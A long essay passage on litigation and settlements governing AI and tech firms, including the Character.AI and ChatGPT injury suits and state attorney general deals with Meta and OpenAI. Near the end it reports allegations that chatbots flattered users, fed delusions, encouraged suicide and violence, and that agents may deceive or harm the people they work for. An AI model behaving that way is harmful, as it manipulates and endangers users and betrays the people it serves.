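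Developers can also train models without private licences. In 2025 the non-profit EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, and used it to train two small open-weight models. These performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of similar size. This shows that useful models can be built this way, but developers who do so go without most recent books and news, which their larger competitors can license.

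A lower market price would not have helped Ross, because Thomson Reuters did not want to license a competitor. Ross closed in 2021 because the lawsuit had made it impossible to raise money.

Computing power costs far more than licences for the largest models, so licence fees alone can't explain why so few companies build them. The fees matter most to small developers that have found cheap ways to train, because they take up a larger share of the budget when computing costs less.

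### Whether Congress would hear more people

Private deals sometimes include people whom no other process would reach. By March 19, 2026, owners had filed 99,450 claims in the Anthropic case, covering fewer than three works each on average. Few of those claimants could have afforded to sue alone.

The right to leave a class is of limited use because members can easily miss the deadline. Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer in Beverly Hills, asked to opt out almost five months late. The court refused because the administrator had mailed him a notice ten weeks before the deadline. Since even an entertainment lawyer missed the deadline, many novelists will probably miss it too.

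Congress would not necessarily represent the excluded groups better. The legal historian Jessica Litman has shown that Congress long relied on the affected industries to negotiate copyright bills among themselves, which left little room for the public or for industries that did not yet exist. When the 1909 Copyright Act no longer suited these industries, they "negotiated agreements that superseded statutory provisions" (Litman 1989, quoted in Chon 2023, *The People's Copyright*). Decades of lobbying and bargaining then produced the 1976 Act, which is still in force.

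García likewise warns that large, well-funded lobbies can capture copyright lawmaking. She sees a similar weakness in private bargaining, where powerful parties can exploit gaps in the statute and in what others know. But she does not condemn every private deal, since lawmakers can learn from some of them what the statute lacks. For example, US radio stations owe performers nothing for playing their recordings, but in 2012 Taylor Swift's label persuaded the broadcaster Clear Channel to pay anyway. Ten years later, senators introduced a bill that would have made such payments compulsory. It did not pass, so artists without Swift's bargaining power still had no right to be paid for radio play.

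Chon asks whether YouTube's private rules differ from its parent company Google's litigation or lobbying of Congress. One difference is that people left out of a statute can read it and campaign to amend it, whereas the session players suing Universal and Warner are still trying to find out which recordings the labels licensed.

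## Confidential settlements of chatbot injury suits

The public knows almost nothing about the most prominent settlement so far over harm to chatbot users. More is known about the record labels' deals with Suno and Udio, because the companies announced the main terms and subscribers ran into the new limits. The chatbot settlement covered five lawsuits against Character Technologies, the start-up behind Character.AI, an app on which people chat with AI versions of fictional characters or real people. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021.

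### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, then discovered his relationship with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. In October 2024 she sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in a Florida federal court. She alleged that the conversations were sexually explicit and harmed her son's mental health, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*.

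Her claims included wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. To win on negligence, she would have had to prove that the company was careless. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product can owe damages even if it was careful, so her strict liability claim depended on whether the app was a product.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit go ahead. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in the conversations. Character Technologies had invoked the First Amendment, comparing the case to one from the 1980s in which parents blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide. Conway said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output, which she described as "words strung together by an LLM", was protected speech.

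Conway had only declined to end the case early over the company's defence that its chatbot's outputs were protected speech, and the company could have raised that defence again with more evidence about how its model produces text. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group whose lawyers represented Garcia, overstated the ruling in its summary, which said that the outputs "are not protected speech".

On January 7, 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed in principle to settle Garcia's suit and the others, which came from Colorado, New York and Texas. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the court filings gave no terms and contained no admission of liability, and that lawyers for the families and for Character.AI declined to comment. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the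 Florida court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or show good cause to reopen it. Tech Justice Law still listed the case as active in its last update on February 18, within the 90 days.

### Questions without an appellate answer

Conway's ruling is one trial judge's opinion, and because the case settled, no appeals court will review it. Other judges have little precedent to follow. In a November 2025 petition attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), lawyers for people suing OpenAI wrote that chatbot injury litigation had "a paucity of appellate authority".

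OpenAI argues in its own cases that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would take it outside strict liability. Courts have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If chatbots are services, families can still sue for negligence, but they will need evidence of what the company knew and decided. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University quoted by JURIST, opposes strict liability because he thinks courts see the harm in front of them but not the wider benefits of AI systems, and so may discourage useful ones. His objection is weaker against design claims, because a family must still prove that a defective design caused the injury.

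If a chatbot's output is speech, the First Amendment could block many claims about what it told someone, though claims about missing age checks might survive. Judge Conway let Character Technologies assert its users' First Amendment rights, so a company could argue that users have a right to receive the text even if no human wrote it.

To prove causation, a family has to show that the death would not have happened without the defect and was a foreseeable result of it. With some exceptions, courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. Chat logs show juries in unusual detail what the software told a user, but much less about the rest of that person's life. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI makes the related argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone,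 according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

**Is an investor or technology partner liable?** In August 2024 Google rehired Character.AI's founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, and licensed some of the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal. The families' lawyers argued that Google shared responsibility because the founders had developed the underlying technology while working there. Google told ABA Journal that it had never helped design or manage Character.AI's models. Conway allowed claims against Google to proceed, and Google joined the settlement, but outsiders cannot tell whether it paid anything. The same question arises in a Connecticut case, in which the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman killed by her son, are suing both OpenAI and its partner Microsoft (Fortune, 2025). Partner liability matters most to victims of small developers,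 whose larger partners may be the only companies able to pay a big judgment.

### What confidentiality removes

The complaints and Conway's ruling are still public, but a complaint contains allegations, which the plaintiff has not yet had to prove. A trial would have tested them with evidence. The settlement leaves the public without four things:

- the sum, which would help other families and companies judge what a similar claim is worth;
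- any safety promises, which parents could use to decide whether to allow the app;
- internal documents, such as test results and warnings from staff, that the companies handed over in discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other relevant evidence;
- testimony from engineers and executives, whom the families' lawyers could have questioned in open court.

One way lawyers keep discovery documents private is through a protective order, which limits what each side may do with the documents it receives. A judge needs good cause to issue one, but the two sides often draft it together and the judge signs it. Most discovery documents never enter the court file, so the public does not see them unless someone uses them in a motion or at trial.

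Sealing applies to documents in the court file. It is harder to get because US courts presume that the public may read their records, so the party that wants secrecy has to justify it.

Many protective orders and settlements require lawyers to return or destroy the other side's documents when the case ends. Lawyers for another family that sues must then request the same documents, and may not know which ones to request. A settlement can also forbid the family to reveal the amount or criticise the company, though such clauses usually exempt court-ordered testimony.

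The Firestone tyre cases are a well-documented example of the harm confidential settlements can do. During the 1990s, drivers and passengers sued after the treads came off Firestone tyres, many of them on Ford Explorers. Firestone settled suits confidentially, and protective orders kept its documents from other victims and the federal traffic safety regulator. The regulator did not open an investigation until May 2000. Firestone recalled about 6.5 million tyres that August, and the regulator eventually linked the tyres to 271 deaths.

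Secrecy was only part of the reason for the delay. The New York Times reported in 2001 that several plaintiffs' lawyers and a safety consultant had noticed the pattern by 1996 but did not tell the regulator because they feared that an inconclusive investigation would hurt their clients. An insurer warned the regulator in 1998, but the regulator failed to act. Still, public documents would have let journalists and other drivers find the pattern without relying on any of these people.

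Chatbot cases differ in that a family can often recover the conversations from a child's account, so the company is not the only holder of some of the evidence. But the family cannot learn from one child's logs how often the same thing happened to others, or what the company's staff knew about it.

### How hidden awards affect safety spending

Secrecy can also make other companies less careful. Suppose a chatbot developer could spend $4 million on better age checks that would remove a 20% chance of a serious injury claim. A company that cares only about money compares the $4 million with the probability of harm multiplied by the award. If such claims have cost other developers $30 million on average, the expected cost of doing nothing is 20% of $30 million, or $6 million, which is more than the age checks would cost.

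If the earlier payments are secret, the developer has to guess.

| What the developer expects a claim to cost | Expected cost without age checks | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million, the true average | $6 million | Buy the age checks |
| $10 million | $2 million | Do nothing |
| $50 million | $10 million | Buy the age checks |
| $10 million or $50 million, equally likely | $6 million | Buy the age checks |

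A developer will skip the age checks only if it expects an award below $20 million, so secrecy does not always weaken deterrence. A developer that overestimates the award will still buy the checks, as will one that is unsure but right on average. Secrecy weakens deterrence when the developer's estimate is too low, which seems most likely at a young company that has never been sued and whose managers would rather not spend the $4 million.

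Keeping documents confidential can also distort a developer's estimate of the risk. If internal tests at another company would have revealed the 20% risk, but the developer assumes 5%, it will calculate an expected cost of only $1.5 million even if it knows the correct award. Disclosing the documents may do more for safety across the industry than disclosing the settlement amount.

Character Technologies and Google know what they paid, so confidentiality does not affect their own calculations. An insurer that covers several developers may learn enough from claims to charge careless ones higher premiums. Garcia's lawyers, who also represented other families suing Character.AI, know what the company was willing to pay, but a family that hires a different firm does not.

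In March 2026, state juries in New Mexico and California returned verdicts against social media companies over harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Unlike the terms of a confidential settlement, those juries' awards are public, so chatbot developers can read them. But awards over social media feeds are an imperfect guide to what harm from a chatbot's conversations may cost.

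### Why families may want secrecy

A trial can expose a grieving family to heavy scrutiny, because a company that disputes causation has a reason to look for other explanations in a child's medical history, friendships and home life. In September 2026, social media companies and the teenagers suing them in California were disputing whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Some of the children in the Character.AI suits are alive. The Texas case identifies one of them only by initials, and a public trial could link that child's name to these events for decades.

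Settlement is also faster, and its outcome is certain. Garcia reached an agreement about 15 months after she sued, whereas a verdict might have led to years of appeals. She could also have lost on any of the open questions described above, perhaps after testifying about her son's death in front of reporters. It would be unreasonable to expect her to take that risk to set a precedent for other people.

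Privacy is a strong reason to withhold a child's messages and medical records. It is a fair reason to withhold the sum, because a family may not want strangers to know it has received a large payment. It does not justify hiding a company's promise about age checks or the results of its safety tests. A company might refuse to make such a promise in public for fear that it would look like an admission. A family could then reasonably accept a secret promise rather than none, though the secrecy would be for the company's benefit.

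Families also differ in what they want. Garcia founded an organisation to warn parents about chatbots, so she evidently did not want silence about the subject. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that he expected to prove to a jury that OpenAI had rushed out a dangerous version of ChatGPT. Lawyers often say such things early in cases that later settle, but a family that mainly wants a public finding has less reason to accept a confidential settlement.

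### What changed at Character.AI

Character.AI is safer for teenagers than it was when Garcia sued, at least on paper, but none of the known changes can be traced to the settlement.

| Change | Date | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for under-18s, a notice after an hour's use, parental controls | Before the settlement | The company's decision, after families had begun to sue |
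| A ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, with age checks | Announced in October 2025 | The company's decision, amid lawsuits and a federal inquiry |
| Telling users that they are talking to AI where they might think otherwise, a protocol for suicidal content, break reminders for minors | Required from January 2026 | California's companion chatbot law, SB 243 |
| Any promise in the settlement | Unknown | Confidential |

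The October 2025 ban is the most important of these. Character Technologies announced it more than two months before the settlement, and said it set "a precedent that prioritizes teen safety". The lawsuits probably contributed, since they gave the company good reason to remove the users most likely to bring more. But the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, was also investigating how chatbots affect children, and legislators were writing new rules. The families' lawyers worried about how the company would carry out the ban, and how suddenly losing the chatbots would affect young users who had become emotionally dependent on them.

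The California law applies to every company that offers a companion chatbot in the state, and it lets injured users sue. Character.AI's own policy goes further by barring minors from open-ended conversation, which the law does not require, but the company can reverse that policy. The settlement may contain a promise to keep the ban, but only the parties could enforce it, and a parent whose child regained access could not know that the company had broken that promise.

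The settlement's terms are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it meets the test for governance set out earlier. There is a stronger case for counting the suits themselves as governance, because they put pressure on the company to change its product and led to a ruling that other plaintiffs now cite.

### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI faces many more injury suits than Character Technologies did. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated 12 of them as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (No. 5431). Coordination puts similar suits from different California courts before one judge. Each family keeps its own claim and decides for itself whether to settle, unlike in a class action.

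OpenAI supported coordinating the cases, while the Raines and another plaintiff, First County Bank, opposed it. Murphy's order paused all 12 cases until a judge took over the joint proceeding. The Raines had sued months before most of the other plaintiffs, so they presumably did not want to wait.

The proceeding had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman by December 1, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The family's 15-year-old son, Mathias Habib, died in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced the Habibs' suit in October, along with two by adults who say ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports a fourth suit from the same group that week and new ones from eight states. OpenAI has denied that its products were responsible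 for Adam Raine's death.

None of the coordinated suits appears to have settled or reached trial by early December 2026, and the court does not seem to have announced a trial date. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* says the families are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

The coordinated cases could still resolve the question that the Character.AI settlement left open. Schulman will have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, and Murphy's order assigns review of the proceeding to California's First Appellate District. A published opinion from that court would bind trial judges throughout the state. But coordination also makes it easier for OpenAI to negotiate with dozens of families at once. If OpenAI loses an early ruling or trial, it may settle the remaining cases before an appeals court rules.

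OpenAI is less able to contain the suits in federal court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a federal wrongful death case because the state proceedings would not resolve all the claims in it. Two weeks later, families of people killed or injured in a February school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven more suits in San Francisco. They allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the authorities, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

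In September, new complaints in the Tumbler Ridge litigation alleged that OpenAI's public relations officials had overruled its safety team, which wanted to refer the account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes this, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). If the cases continue, both sides will have to produce evidence about who made the decision, but a confidential settlement could leave the public with only the allegation and OpenAI's denial.

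OpenAI also tried to keep the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT sealed, but Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on December 3 (CP24, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). She found that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had given no compelling reason for secrecy, and that a blanket request was especially inappropriate because the press had already reported many of the messages (Faisal, *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, 2026). Tactical advice, instructions for making weapons and some identifying details will stay sealed, as the plaintiffs had asked. The rest is due to become public on December 8, and a later settlement could not easily make it secret again.

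## Settlements with state attorneys general as a model for AI safety rules

State attorneys general can get a company to make safety promises on the public record, which a family that settles privately often cannot do. An attorney general is a state's chief lawyer, elected by voters in most states. In August 2026 nearly all state attorneys general settled with Meta over its teenage users, and by the end of November ten were suing OpenAI.

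### Suing on behalf of the public

An attorney general sues on behalf of the public, usually under a state law against unfair or deceptive business practices. A family suing over its own loss has to prove that the product caused it, but the state may not have to prove what caused a particular death, because showing that the company misled consumers about safety can be enough. The state can ask for financial penalties and an order changing how the company behaves.

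The public gets no notice of such a settlement and has no right to opt out, but people usually keep their own claims. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta's settlement with the states did not affect suits by individuals and school districts. A parent who dislikes the terms can still sue Meta over a child's injury, but can do little about the terms except vote for another attorney general.

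A state settlement is normally public, because the parties file it in court and the state's lawyers answer to voters, but it can still be hard to read. Keller (2026) points out in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* that TikTok's September 2026 settlement with Alabama appeared at 4:30 on a Friday afternoon as an unsearchable PDF.

If the settlement is a consent judgment, the state can return to the same court when the company breaks a promise. The state has to prove only that the company disobeyed the order, and the judge can impose fines. Facebook accepted a comparable privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated that order. The 2012 order made the penalty possible but did not prevent the conduct.

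Judges review these agreements lightly. The *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), in which Meta and 29 states asked a federal court in California to approve their deal, sets out the test. The terms must be fair, reasonable and equitable, must not violate the law or public policy, and must fall within the general scope of the case the states pleaded. A judge may presume that a deal is valid if experienced lawyers negotiated it at arm's length.

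The parties filed that motion on August 26, and the court entered the judgment the same day, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. The Anthropic settlement took more than ten months from signature to final approval. The judge in the Meta case, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, already knew the case from overseeing the litigation for years and hearing the first days of a trial, but nobody outside the case had time to object to rules for most American teenagers.

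### The tobacco settlement of 1998

The usual model for such agreements is the Master Settlement Agreement between the states and the cigarette makers. Smokers had sued the companies for decades and almost always lost, partly because juries blamed the smokers for smoking. Starting in 1994, the states sued to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers. In November 1998 the four largest manufacturers settled with 46 states; the other four states had already made their own deals. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years, to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in advertising, and to put millions of internal documents online.

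A cigarette maker that did not sign would owe nothing and could undercut those that did. The agreement gave the states a financial reason to prevent this. If the companies that signed lost more than two percentage points of market share to those that had not, their annual payment could fall by 3% for each further point, so a loss of five points could cost the states 9% of that year's money. A state could protect its share by passing and diligently enforcing a law that made companies outside the settlement pay into escrow for every cigarette they sold, as security against future claims.

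All 46 states passed one. The agreement therefore governed companies that had taken no part in it, through laws that legislatures had to vote on in public. Smaller manufacturers could also join, and those that did so within 90 days owed nothing on sales up to roughly their existing market share. Companies founded later could not get this exemption, which is one reason Nagareda complained that the settlement restricted competition from new entrants.

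The money did less for public health than the states had implied in their lawsuits. The agreement did not require states to spend it on preventing smoking, and most spent the bulk of it on other things.

### What Meta agreed to

The states began investigating social media companies together in 2021, according to the Colorado Attorney General. In October 2023 a group of them sued Meta in federal court, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to hook young users, misled the public about the dangers, and collected data on children under 13 in violation of a federal privacy law. The case went to trial in Oakland on August 18, 2026, and Meta settled in the second week, denying wrongdoing. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had been due to testify, according to Associated Press and Colorado Sun reporters Ortutay, Chan and Paul.

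Reports differ on how many attorneys general settled, and Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) gives both 51 and 52. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) lists 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories in the main agreement, a total of 51. The 52nd is probably Texas, which settled separately for more than $1 billion. The joint motion in the federal suit names only 29 states as plaintiffs, so the other 18 states joined the settlement without having been part of that suit.

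Meta must pay the 51 about $12 billion and could owe about $5 billion more, for a maximum of $17.1 billion. The guaranteed part equals about 22 days of Meta's 2025 revenue, which PBS puts at $201 billion. Colorado will receive its share over nine years. If the other states do too, the guaranteed payments would average $1.3 billion a year, or less than 1% of Meta's annual revenue. Some of the money settles the states' separate claims over Facebook's sharing of user data with companies such as Cambridge Analytica before the 2016 election.

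The main conduct terms apply to teenagers' accounts on Facebook and Instagram:

- a default daily limit, which PPC Land puts at two hours, and a default block at night;
- muted notifications during school hours and hidden counts of likes;
- the choice of a chronological feed that does not use the teenager's personal data;
- no filters that imitate certain kinds of cosmetic surgery;
- more controls for parents.

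Meta says teenagers cannot turn off the daily limit themselves. These rules work only if the company knows who is a teenager, so it must also build an age assurance system, which estimates or checks users' ages. Within a year it must distinguish between children under 13, teenagers and adults with a specified accuracy. To train a model that recognises children, Meta needs data about children, which privacy law restricts. The attorneys general therefore gave up their child-privacy claims over that data, and Meta's duty to build the model depends on that release, according to ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology site.

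Fortune (2026) reports that an independent auditor will check compliance for five years. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree on the auditor, who can see raw data, internal documents and staff communications and can report concerns directly to the committee. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

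These powers go well beyond the known terms of the licensing deals, in which publishers and musicians mostly have to take the developer's word. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents can read what Meta promised but may never see the evidence of whether it complied. The tobacco companies, by contrast, had to publish documents that researchers still use.

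None of these terms is about AI chatbots. The joint motion defines the covered platforms as Facebook and Instagram, which leaves out Meta's separate AI app. Teenagers who are locked out of Instagram at night can still use chatbots in other apps. Time a teenager spends talking to an AI character inside Instagram would presumably count towards the daily limit, but the listed terms don't restrict what the character may say.

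### Paying states to bind competitors

Meta owes the extra $5 billion only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap come under what the agreement calls "substantively equivalent obligations" and take on comparable payments. If they do, the rules for Meta also get stricter, with a longer block at night and a lower daily limit.

The clause addresses the risk that teenagers will leave an app that limits their time for one that does not. This risk gives each company a reason to wait for the others to act first. Meta itself writes that teenagers who meet a restriction on one app "simply move to another". On the day of the settlement, it published an open letter urging TikTok and YouTube to accept the same rules.

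It also gives the states a financial interest in what Meta's competitors do. Divided equally among the 51 jurisdictions, $5 billion would be about $98 million each. An attorney general negotiating with Snap might think Snap needs different rules, for instance because its users mostly send messages to friends. But if those rules were not equivalent to Meta's, the states could forfeit the money. The clause therefore favours Meta's list of remedies over others that might suit a competitor better.

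The extra payment may be a bargain for Meta. Raffoul and colleagues, in *Social media platforms generate billions of dollars in annual revenue from U.S. youth* (2023), estimated that Instagram earned about $4 billion from American users aged 13 to 17 in 2022. Spread over nine years, $5 billion is about $560 million a year, or 14% of those earnings. Meta gains more than it pays if matching rules protect more than about a seventh of Instagram's teenage business from competitors. This comparison leaves out Facebook, growth since 2022 and the cost of the stricter limits, so it shows only that the clause could plausibly pay for itself.

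Keller calls the clause a bounty and has found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose specific rules on its competitors. The tobacco agreement comes fairly close, since it cut the states' income if they failed to burden companies outside the deal. But a legislature had to pass each escrow law, while under the Meta settlement an attorney general can bring competitors under the rules without a vote, by suing them and settling.

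The terms already show some signs of spreading. TikTok's settlement with Alabama, signed a month after Meta's, contains similar product changes, in places in identical words. Anyone can compare the two texts, which is mostly not possible with the copyright deals. TikTok's settlement also includes a conditional payment. Alabama gets $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok, so it has a reason to persuade them. Keller considers this an even more serious "cooptation of government power" than Meta's clause. An attorney general is supposed to decide whether to settle based on the interests of the state's own residents, but the bonus gives Alabama a stake in what officials elsewhere decide for their residents.

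### Critics and defenders of the Meta settlement

Several critics think the settlement does too little. Arturo Béjar, who once led child safety work at Meta and testified at the trial, warned parents not to treat it as an "all clear". Jennifer King of Stanford University pointed out that it does not address infinite scroll, the design that keeps loading new posts. Meetali Jain, who directs Tech Justice Law, thinks it relies too heavily on parents to supervise their children when the company could have changed the algorithms that hold children's attention. EPIC, a US privacy group, wants action on the underlying data practices. *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice* (Swift and Dinzeo, 2026) similarly argues that the deal leaves Meta's core business of recommending posts largely intact.

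New Mexico did not settle, and earlier in August it won a judgment of nearly $1 billion against Meta, or roughly $450 per resident. Under the settlement, Colorado, which helped lead the multistate case, will get nearly $615 million, or about $100 per resident, and Virginia will get $353 million, or about $40 per resident. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, considers the settlement weaker, according to Fortune. His state's result is larger per resident, but Meta can appeal the judgment, which it cannot do with a settlement it signed.

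Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, defended the terms as "well beyond what any court has ordered". A jury can award money and a judge can forbid deception, but it is hard to imagine either designing a schedule of night-time blocks and hiring an auditor. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) adds that both sides give something up in any settlement and that advocacy groups are rarely satisfied. James Steyer, who runs the children's media group Common Sense Media, thought that the evidence emerging at trial and a pending California bill had pushed Meta to settle. If he is right, the agreement depended on courts and legislatures continuing to act.

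Weiser's defence invites the opposite complaint, that if no court would order these limits, perhaps a state should not obtain them by threatening a company with enormous damages. A law imposing them would face a First Amendment challenge. The amendment protects minors as well as adults, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that banned the sale of violent video games to children. Virginia passed a law in 2025 that limits users under 16 to an hour a day on each social media app unless a parent changes the setting. NetChoice, a trade association to which Meta belongs, sued to block it, but less than a year later Meta accepted a similar limit by contract.

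A company can waive its own constitutional objections but not those of its users, and the teenagers whose access changed had no lawyer in the negotiation. A defender could reply that Meta was always free to close its apps at night, that parents can adjust many of the settings, and that the states had gathered years of evidence about Meta. That evidence is a good reason for strict terms against Meta but a weak one for applying the same terms to Snap, which the trial was not about.

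The settlement may also strengthen Meta against competitors. The release for training an age model covers only Meta and its affiliates, so a competitor that had to build a similar system would have to negotiate its own release or risk a privacy suit. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta was trying to shift the whole industry to strict age checks, and that this might work. He thought Meta's other aim, to stop the many private lawsuits, would fail.

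### OpenAI's promises to Delaware and California

By then, the attorneys general of Delaware and California had negotiated with OpenAI over safety without suing it. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and later ran its business through a subsidiary that the non-profit controlled. To raise money more easily, it wanted to turn the subsidiary into an ordinary share-issuing company. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and both states' attorneys general supervise charities, so either could have gone to court to stop the change.

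On October 28, 2025, Kathy Jennings of Delaware published a statement that she did not object, and Rob Bonta of California signed a memorandum of understanding. Both relied on promises from OpenAI. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the new company, OpenAI Group. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. But OpenAI promised that on questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

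The most concrete promise concerns the Safety and Security Committee, the Foundation committee that oversees how the company develops and releases its models. It can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. Its chairman, Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, whose meetings he may attend as an observer. Within a year, at least one other Foundation director also had to have no seat on the company's board. OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

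The committee's power to stop a release is closer to an AI safety rule than anything in the Meta settlement, because it covers the decision that matters most and the committee can use it before anyone is hurt. OpenAI cannot quietly abolish the committee to launch a product sooner, as it might have done with an internal policy.

OpenAI's promises are harder to enforce than Meta's. There was no lawsuit, so there is no judgment that a court could enforce through fines. If OpenAI breaks its word, Jennings or Bonta would have to sue. Delaware law lets shareholders with at least 2% of a public benefit corporation, but not its users, sue over the directors' duty to balance profit against the company's purpose. Large investors are unlikely to complain that OpenAI released a profitable model too soon. The announced terms include no outside auditor, so the attorneys general depend largely on what OpenAI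 tells them.

An agreement can give the committee the power to halt a release, but it can't make the members use that power when billions of dollars depend on the launch. The Foundation's directors choose the committee's members, and most of those directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

The approval of two attorneys general did not bind the others. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14, each in its own state courts, and Oregon sued in November. Coalitions of attorneys general had already written to AI companies in 2025 about sexual conversations with children and about chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions, according to the Illinois Attorney General. On the day of the Meta settlement, Weiser said that "AI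 chatbots pose a comparable concern" (Whitford and Miller 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*).

Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight October suits share the same lawyers and long identical passages. The states' main allegation is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe and reliable. They allege that the products encouraged violence and suicide, reinforced paranoia, and gave dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice. The states also argue that some models' flattery and imitated emotion kept people using the models and made users dependent. They allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and did too little to find out which users were children. Montana bases its data claims on its own privacy law.

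In their complaints, the states treat several of OpenAI's public commitments as part of a façade. One is a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, presumably the 20% it promised in 2023. Another is its non-profit status, which the states say it has largely abandoned. Jennings and Bonta had approved the restructuring a year earlier on the understanding that the non-profit would stay in control. If a developer reaches an agreement with one attorney general, another may use that agreement as evidence against it.

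Deception claims can discourage companies from making safety promises, because each promise gives the states another statement to test. If OpenAI loses, other developers may publish fewer or vaguer commitments. Claims that a practice is unfair are less likely to have this effect, because they don't depend on what the company said about the practice.

Unlike the Meta case, the suits also raise the conduct of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The states are concerned that these agents may commit computer crimes or deceive and harm the people they work for. They cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Iowa's complaint includes a separate count on OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

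That separate count could matter in a settlement because the test in the Meta case was whether the agreed terms came within the general scope of the states' pleadings. If Iowa's courts take a similar view, a judge there could readily approve rules on how OpenAI tests its agents. A complaint only about chatbots and children would be a weaker basis for those rules.

### Which of Meta's terms would suit an AI developer

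In the Law360 article *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance*, lawyers at Snell & Wilmer say attorneys general are using settlements to make lasting changes to products and institutions. If the states settle with OpenAI, the Meta agreement will be an obvious starting point, but only some of it would suit OpenAI.

| Term in Meta's settlement | How it would work for OpenAI |
|---|---|
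| Daily limit and night-time block | Could reduce dependence on a chatbot, but would also interrupt homework, and one short conversation can do serious harm |
| Age assurance | Fits well, because the states already complain about how OpenAI identifies children |
| Controls for parents | Fits well for children, but does nothing for vulnerable adults |
| Chronological feed and hidden likes | No direct equivalent; the nearest would be limits on flattery and simulated affection |
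| Outside auditor | Fits well, if the auditor can test models as well as inspect records |
| Payment that depends on competitors | Possible for a few large developers, but not for models that anyone can download |

Restrictions on what a chatbot says would be harder to defend in court than a time limit, because they come closer to regulating speech. OpenAI could agree to them anyway, as Meta agreed to its limits. The states would then have rules for chatbots that no court had approved in a contested case, and other developers would face pressure to accept the same rules.

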